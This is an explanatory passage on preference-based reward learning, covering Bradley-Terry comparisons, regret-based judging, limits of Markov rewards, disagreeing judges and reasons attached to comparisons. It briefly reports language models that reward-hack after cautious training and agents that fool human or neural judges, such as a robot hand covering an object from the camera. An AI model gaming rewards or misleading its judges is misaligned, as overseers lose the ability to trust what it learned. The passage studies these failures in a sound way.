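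*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) also found that a more cautious start can make later training less safe. In language models trained to reason, more caution while learning from recorded data led to more reward hacking once the models began to learn from new attempts.

### Can a human breeder be fooled?

When someone breeds agents by eye, there is no reward model for the agents to exploit. Picbreeder's users bred pictures this way, including recognisable skulls and cars. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014) used the same kind of drawing network, but let a neural network that recognises handwritten digits choose which pictures would reproduce. Within a few generations, that network was 99.99% confident that the pictures showed digits, although people could not recognise any.

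A breeder can still be wrong about what the picture or recording shows. If a breeder had watched the robot hand from the same camera, a hand that covered the object would probably have looked like a good parent, and its offspring would have inherited the behaviour. Nobody seems to have tested this. In the nearest Super Mario case, the player selects a Mario for collecting coins when it was only jumping at a pipe.

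Breeding limits the damage partly because it searches few candidates. If nine candidates are equally good and the player's judgement of each has a random error, the best-looking one will seem about 1.5 standard deviations better than it is, compared with 3.2 for the best-looking of 1,000. The player also judges again in every generation, so a random mistake is unlikely to last, but a behaviour that consistently misleads the player can persist unless the player changes the camera or the level.

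This protection disappears when a program selects on the breeder's behalf. The Approximate User tests far more designs on its model of the user than it shows on the screen, so evolution has many chances to find designs that the model rates highly but the user does not like. The user can reject these designs on the next screen, but must first notice what is wrong with them.

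## What can comparisons between behaviours not specify?

A reward model trained on judges' answers can teach an agent the wrong behaviour even if the judges never press the wrong key, are never fooled and answer as many questions as the program asks. Some parts of a goal do not affect the answers, and some goals cannot be expressed as a step-by-step reward.

### Should the agent finish or keep going?

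Suppose Mario has to reach the flag quickly without bumping into things. Rewards of −1 for an ordinary step and −3 for a step with a bump express this goal, because the run ends at the flag and the penalties stop. The table shows what happens if a programmer adds 4 to the reward for every step.

| | Original reward | With 4 added |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary step | −1 | 3 |
| Step with a bump | −3 | 1 |
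| Clip A: 25 ordinary steps | −25 | 75 |
| Clip B: 20 ordinary steps and 5 bumps | −35 | 65 |
| Difference between the clips | 10 | 10 |
| Full run: flag after 100 ordinary steps | −100 | 300 |
| Full run: 1,000 ordinary steps without reaching the flag | −1,000 | 3,000 |

Both clips gain 4 × 25 = 100 points. As with the Atari reward model, this leaves the Bradley-Terry prediction unchanged, because for any constant *c* and clips of *L* steps,

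(*R*<sub>A</sub> + *cL*) − (*R*<sub>B</sub> + *cL*) = *R*<sub>A</sub> − *R*<sub>B</sub>

Even unlimited comparisons between such clips cannot show which column is right. But an agent trained on the first column heads for the flag, while one trained on the second avoids it for as long as possible.

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) makes this point about an agent that has to reach a goal on a grid. In the paper's experiments with such tasks, the usual formula failed catastrophically without a workaround, whether the judges were people or programs.

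The problem disappears if every run has the same length, because the constant then adds the same amount to every run. Knox and colleagues suspect this is partly why researchers so often fix the length of runs. Hiding the ends of games, as the 2017 Atari system did, has a similar effect. Clips that include the end of a run also help. If one clip ends after 5 steps and the other lasts 25, adding *c* to every step changes the difference between their totals by 20*c*, so the judge's answer gives some information about *c*.

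### Which rewards fit the same answers?

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what a program could learn from unlimited comparisons. In the most favourable case, the judge compares clips of every length and chooses with exactly the probabilities that the Bradley-Terry formula gives. The answers then determine the reward for everything that can happen in the game, including any constant added to every step's reward, because the judge also compares single steps with an empty clip, whose total is 0. If the judge prefers a step to the empty clip 27% of the time, that step's reward must be ln(0.27 / 0.73) ≈ −1. Judges in experiments normally compare clips of equal length, and Skalse and colleagues leave the effect of such limits to future work.

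If the judge compares only whole runs, the program cannot tell when the agent earned its reward. Suppose that an agent needs two steps to reach a goal worth 10. A reward function could pay all 10 points on the second step, or 4 on the first and 6 on the second, and the total would be the same. In general, comparisons of whole runs cannot detect a change of the form

*r*′ = *r* + γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

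where *s* and *s*′ are the situations before and after the step, and Φ assigns a number to each situation. (Φ must be the same for all starting situations and 0 once the run is over.) In the example, γ is 1 and Φ is 4 at the halfway point and 0 elsewhere. This change, called potential shaping, is harmless because it never alters which policy is best.

A judge who never makes a mistake can reveal less than one who sometimes does. In an example adapted from Knox and colleagues, Mario can stay on a ledge, which is worth 0, or jump for a distant platform. Half the jumps succeed, and the rest end in a fall worth −10. If landing is worth 11, jumping gains 0.5 on average, so Mario should jump. If landing is worth 9, jumping loses 0.5 on average, so he should stay. An error-free judge gives the same answers in both cases, preferring landing to staying and staying to falling, so those answers do not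 show whether Mario should jump.

If a judge errs more often on close calls, the error rates also show how large the differences are. But they would be hard to use here because the errors would be so rare. According to the formula, the judge would wrongly prefer staying to landing about once in 60,000 answers if landing is worth 11, and once in 8,000 if it is worth 9. People's errors also may not follow the formula.

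Skalse and colleagues show that comparisons between gambles provide the missing information. For example, a judge could compare ten attempts at the jump with ten recordings of Mario staying on the ledge and choose the better set.

### What do people mean by "better"?

The usual formula assumes that a judge prefers the clip with the higher total reward. Knox and colleagues give an example in which this seems wrong. In one clip, a car drives fast towards a brick wall but has not hit it when the clip ends. In the other, a car that was about to crash escapes with a scrape. The first car has lost no points and the second has lost one, but most people would probably prefer the second clip.

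Knox and colleagues propose that people judge by regret, which measures how far the agent fell short of the best possible play. If chance plays no part in the game, the regret of a clip is

*V*<sub>start</sub> − (*R* + *V*<sub>end</sub>)

where *R* is the total reward in the clip, and *V*<sub>start</sub> and *V*<sub>end</sub> are the highest totals that a perfect player could still earn from its first and last moments. With invented numbers, the two clips compare as follows:

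| | Heading for the wall | Escaping with a scrape |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible total from the start | 0 | −1 |
| Reward during the clip | 0 | −1 |
| Best possible total from the end | −100 | 0 |
| Regret | 0 − (0 − 100) = 100 | −1 − (−1 + 0) = 0 |

The summed-reward formula gives a 73% chance that the judge prefers the first clip. If the same formula uses regret instead, where lower is better, it gives a nearly 100% chance that the judge prefers the second.

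The difference between judging by total reward and judging by regret also matters in games like chess, where nobody scores until the end. Any two clips from the middle of a game have a total reward of 0, so a judge who compared total rewards would call every such pair a tie. A judge who goes by regret can prefer the clip with better moves, but has to be able to recognise them.

To find out how people judge behaviour, Knox and colleagues recruited participants on Mechanical Turk to compare clips of a delivery van on a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and each move cost $1 or $2. Coins and roadblocks changed the total slightly. The participants learned these rules and drove the van themselves before judging. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 participants.

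Regret predicted people's answers better than summed reward did, but neither predicted individual answers well. The average loss was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing, which correspond to giving the participant's actual choice a typical probability of 57%, 54% and 50%. Even among pairs of clips with the same difference in total reward, people tended to prefer the clip in which the van's position improved more.

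The two accounts differed less in the routes that the agents learned. With about 180 answers or more, both led to near-perfect deliveries. With 18 to 90 answers, the regret account did so more often. Some of the clip pairs were included only to help the summed-reward model, which, without them, did worse than random driving.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines the case where people judge by regret but the program assumes that they add up rewards. The "reward" it learns for each action is then the action's advantage under perfect play, which is 0 for the best action and negative for the others. An agent that always takes the action with the highest learned reward will play well, so the mistake can be harmless. But the comparisons still do not determine what constant is added to every learned reward. If the reward model gives the best action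 0.5 instead of 0, an agent that maximises total reward has a reason to keep the game going.

Judging by regret also makes it harder to reuse the learned reward in a different level. Suppose that landing a jump is worth 4, falling is worth −2, and each happens half the time. The average is 1, as it would be if landing were worth 0 and falling were worth 2. Regret depends only on the average, so it can't distinguish these two reward functions. In a new level where every jump succeeds, however, the first gives 4 per jump and the second gives 0. Skalse and colleagues prove that this kind of ambiguity affects anything a program can calculate from the values of actions under perfect play, which includes regret.

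*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) notes that summed reward remains attractive because it is simpler to use and so much research builds on it. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either way, depending on how they are trained and what they are asked. The contractors in the 2017 Atari experiments, for example, were told to judge only what happened inside the clip.

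### Are there goals that no reward can express?

The reward functions discussed so far are Markov, meaning that they depend only on the current situation, the action and what happens immediately afterwards. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved that some goals have no Markov reward that expresses them. Such goals can be sets of acceptable policies, rankings of policies or rankings of runs.

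A variation on one of their examples shows why. Suppose a level has two rooms with a coin in each, and the agent passes through both. The player wants it to take one coin and leave the other for a teammate. Let *x* be the extra reward for taking the coin in the first room rather than leaving it, and *y* the same for the second room.

- Taking only the first coin must be better than taking none, so *x* > 0.
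- Taking only the second coin must be better than taking both, so *x* < 0.

No value of *x* satisfies both conditions, and by the same argument, no value of *y* works either. If an error-free judge compares runs with one coin to runs with none or both, the reward model's best fit is *x* = *y* = 0. It then gives every answer a probability of 50%, even though the judge's preferences are clear.

In Abel and colleagues' example, three of the four possible policies are acceptable, as when a player doesn't mind the agent taking no coins or one, but objects to it taking both. No Markov reward makes the first three equally good and the fourth worse. A reward of −1 per coin at least puts taking both last, with totals of 0, −1, −1 and −2.

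An obvious remedy is to let the reward depend on what happened earlier. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, a paper that Abel and Dabney also worked on, start from preferences between histories, which are complete records of what an agent observed and did. If these preferences satisfy four standard conditions of rational choice, each history *h* has a utility *u*(*h*). The reward for a new event *t* can then be the change in utility:

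*r* = *u*(*h* followed by *t*) − *u*(*h*)

In the coin example, the utility is 1 with one coin and 0 with none or both. The first coin earns +1 and the second earns −1, whichever room comes first.

The agent or the reward function must then remember the first coin. Abel and colleagues point out that rewards based on history are hard to learn because so many histories are possible. With two possible actions per step, 25 steps allow more than 33 million sequences. Adding a coin counter to the observations would be enough here, but a designer has to know that the number of coins matters. Some of the systems described earlier have a limited memory of this kind. For instance, the NetHack agent trained with Llama 2 earned less for a message the more often that message had appeared.

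Bowling and colleagues also identify the extra condition under which no memory is needed. For an event *t* and two possible continuations A and B,

*u*(*t* then A) − *u*(*t* then B) = γ(*t*) × [*u*(A) − *u*(B)]

where γ(*t*) is between 0 and 1. An earlier event may make a later choice matter less, but it may not reverse the preference. The coins break this rule. If *t* is taking the first coin, A is taking the second and B is leaving it, the left side is 0 − 1 = −1, while the right side is γ(*t*) × (1 − 0), which cannot be negative.

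Another solution is to use several Markov rewards at once. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that several rewards can always characterise a set of acceptable policies, as long as the policies do not choose actions at random. For the coins, one reward could count the coins taken and another the coins left, and each would have to reach at least 1. The paper does not provide an algorithm for checking whether such rewards exist, and its results do not cover preferences between runs.

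### Circles and disagreements

A scalar reward also cannot represent circular preferences. If a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, the total for A would have to be higher than itself. Bowling and colleagues exclude such preferences with one of their four conditions, arguing that a coherent goal cannot contain a circle. This is reasonable for one person's goal, but less so if "better" means "would win against", because wins among the best NERO teams are circular.

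Circles can also arise among judges who are each perfectly consistent. Suppose that three people rank a fast, a cautious and a funny Enduro driver:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Fast | Cautious | Funny |
| Judge 2 | Cautious | Funny | Fast |
| Judge 3 | Funny | Fast | Cautious |

Two of the three people prefer the fast driver to the cautious one, two prefer the cautious driver to the funny one, and two prefer the funny driver to the fast one. A single reward model trained on all their answers would fit them best by giving the three drivers the same score.

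Some researchers avoid this problem by modelling the preferences directly. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* describes Nash Learning from Human Feedback, a 2024 method for language models that treats training as a game between two policies. Each policy's payoff is the probability that people prefer its output to the other's. With the three drivers, the solution is to choose one at random for each race. This mixture wins (1/2 + 1/3 + 2/3) / 3 = 50% of judgements against the fast driver, and the same against the other two. No majority prefers any single driver to the mixture, although each judge still gets their least favourite a third of the time.

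The average preference in such a game can still hide disagreement. If half the judges prefer a new driver to the old one 90% of the time and the other half only 10% of the time, the average is 50%, the same as if every judge were indifferent. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* therefore gives extra weight to bad outcomes. In its tests on language models, this improved safety without significantly reducing how often people's preferences favoured the replies. A game designer could do the same for groups of players, but would have to decide how much one group's dislike should count against another's enjoyment.

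### What does a clip leave out?

A recording shows what an agent did but not what it was responding to. Even an honest judge may therefore reward a Mario agent that collects coins only because it is jumping at a pipe.

Judges may never see rare situations. If something happens once in a million steps, an Atari agent will meet it about 50 times during training. But a random sample of 275,000 steps, the most that the judges saw in 2017, has only a 24% chance of including it. The reward model's estimate must then be based on other situations. The same is true of things that cannot happen in the training game, since comparisons put no limit on their reward. If a new level makes them possible, the agent may be rewarded for the wrong behaviour.

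Judges also have to guess what happens after a clip ends. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, had people compare 20-step clips of a racing car. As the regret account predicts, people judged a clip worse if the car was approaching a pothole or another car, even if it had not hit it by the end. These judgements helped the agent avoid accidents, but a judge who guesses wrongly about the next few seconds will mislead the agent.

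In team games, the result of a clip does not show which players earned it. A NERO team may win while one robot stands in a corner, and if a judge prefers the whole clip, that robot can get credit too. The judge could instead be asked which team member contributed more, but comparing a defender with an attacker makes little sense because they have different jobs.

Mu, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Agent-Specific Preference*, give each agent its own judge, which compares clips by how well that agent did its job and helped the others. The method trains a reward model for each agent and adds the models' outputs to get a team reward. Mu and colleagues report results comparable to training on the game's true reward. But the judges were programs with hand-written rules for each role, so someone had already worked out what each agent should contribute.

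Their theory guarantees only a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can improve the result by changing its behaviour alone. Suppose two robots earn 10 if they both go right, 5 if they both go left and 0 if they split up. Going left together is an equilibrium, because either robot would reduce the reward to 0 by switching alone, but going right together would earn twice as much.

### Do reasons help?

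A comparison is more informative if the judge also explains it. Kazantzidis and colleagues applied this idea to safety in a car-racing game. Like ReQueST, their system first learns a simulator from recordings. A person then drives in this simulator for about five minutes, making some mistakes on purpose, and judges pairs of clips from these drives.

The judge says whether each clip is safe, and chooses between them only if both are. The program turns the answer into a target for the reward model:

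| Answer | Target probability for the preferred clip |
|---|---|
| Only the preferred clip is safe | 100% |
| Both are safe, and one is better | 75% |
| Both are unsafe, or they are equally good | 50% for each |

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a target of 75% corresponds to a difference of ln 3 ≈ 1.1 between the totals. No finite difference is enough to reach 100%, so training towards that target keeps pushing the totals of safe and unsafe clips further apart. A target below 100% therefore specifies the size of the difference, which error-free comparisons do not. But the researchers chose the 75%, so they, rather than the judge who decides which clips are unsafe, determine how much being unsafe matters.

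After 500 comparisons, the car slowed carefully for bends and spent significantly less time on the grass than cars trained on plain comparisons. It also covered less of the track than a car trained on comparisons that allowed ties. The reasons added only about half a second to each answer, which took 7.9 seconds on average. Kazantzidis and colleagues offer a proof that such rewards put safety first, but it shows only that the safety answers influence the reward model more strongly while it is still uncertain, and does not guarantee that the car will drive safely.

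These results came from one person's answers, but a second person judged the same clips. Excluding pairs that either person skipped, the two disagreed on 2% of pairs with an unsafe clip and 23% of pairs in which both clips were safe. The disagreements were mostly about debatable cases, such as zigzagging or driving close to the kerb. The car trained on the second person's answers also stayed off the grass but drove nearer to the edge, apparently because that person had judged more of the borderline clips safe.

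Separate reasons also let a designer prioritise some dangers over others. In a version with potholes, slightly lowering the target for pothole answers produced a car that almost never left the road but hit more potholes. Lowering the target for grass answers did the reverse. When other cars were added, the priorities could interfere with each other. If collisions with cars counted for less, the agent also hit more potholes, because the collisions pushed it into them.

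*Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* uses reasons differently. People compared 350 pairs of routes for an off-road robot and ticked reasons such as "safe clearance" or "smoothness". The reward model had to predict the reasons as well as the choice. The researchers also tested a penalty for rewards that were very large or changed abruptly from step to step, since many different step-by-step rewards fit the same comparisons. They added the learned reward to a hand-written one, and three people compared the resulting routes without knowing which method had produced them. These are the results with the learned reward at the higher of two weights:

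| Reward model trained on | Robot reached its goal | Route preferred by raters |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons only | 65.0% | 23.1% |
| Comparisons and reasons | 68.3% | 66.6% |
| Comparisons and penalty | 81.7% | 81.8% |
| All three | 73.3% | 80.0% |

Reasons made the routes much more popular with the raters, but the penalty for erratic rewards did at least as well alone and required no extra work from the judges. At the lower weight, using all three gave the highest success rate, but the raters again liked the routes from the penalty alone about as much. In this task, much of the benefit of reasons may have come from ruling out erratic rewards. The racing car could not have learned from such a penalty that grass is dangerous, so reasons are probably more useful when the judge knows something that the comparisons do not show.

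### What if the judge wants something new?

All these reward models rely on the assumption that the judge wants the same thing throughout. Mu and colleagues explicitly assume that the judge's criteria are stable and that a true reward function underlies the answers. Someone breeding agents by eye, however, can switch to a new goal whenever a recording suggests one.

A breeder can change which behaviour they select without changing their goal. A breeder who wants Mario to kill enemies may first choose a Mario who jumps and narrowly misses them, then reject him once another Mario lands on them. A fixed reward of 1 for a near miss and 3 for a kill would lead to the same choices. But if a judge gives 500 answers in favour of cautious driving and then 500 in favour of fast driving, no fixed reward fits both sets. A reward model trained on all 1,000 may score the two styles equally, even though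 the judge had a clear preference at every moment.

In breeding, a new preference takes effect with the next choice, without the player having to contradict a record of earlier answers. This suits people who are still finding out what they want, as Picbreeder's users often were. But earlier choices determined which candidates exist, so a new goal may be out of reach without starting again. Breeding also produces no model of the player's taste that could be used to train another agent later.

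A fixed reward suits a goal that is already settled. It can guide millions of steps of unattended play, and the program can use the judge's earlier answers to spot possible mistakes. Kazantzidis and colleagues tested a check that prompts the judge to review any answer that differs too much from the reward models' predictions. It easily caught clear oversights in their tests. But a judge who had sincerely changed their mind would trigger the same warning, so the program would have to ask the judge whether the answer was a mistake or a change of mind.

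Discarding old comparisons is a partial compromise. The 2017 Atari system kept only the latest 3,000, so a judge with a new goal could have replaced them all in three to four hours. A breeder can start selecting for a new goal with one click, though the agents may take many generations to adapt.
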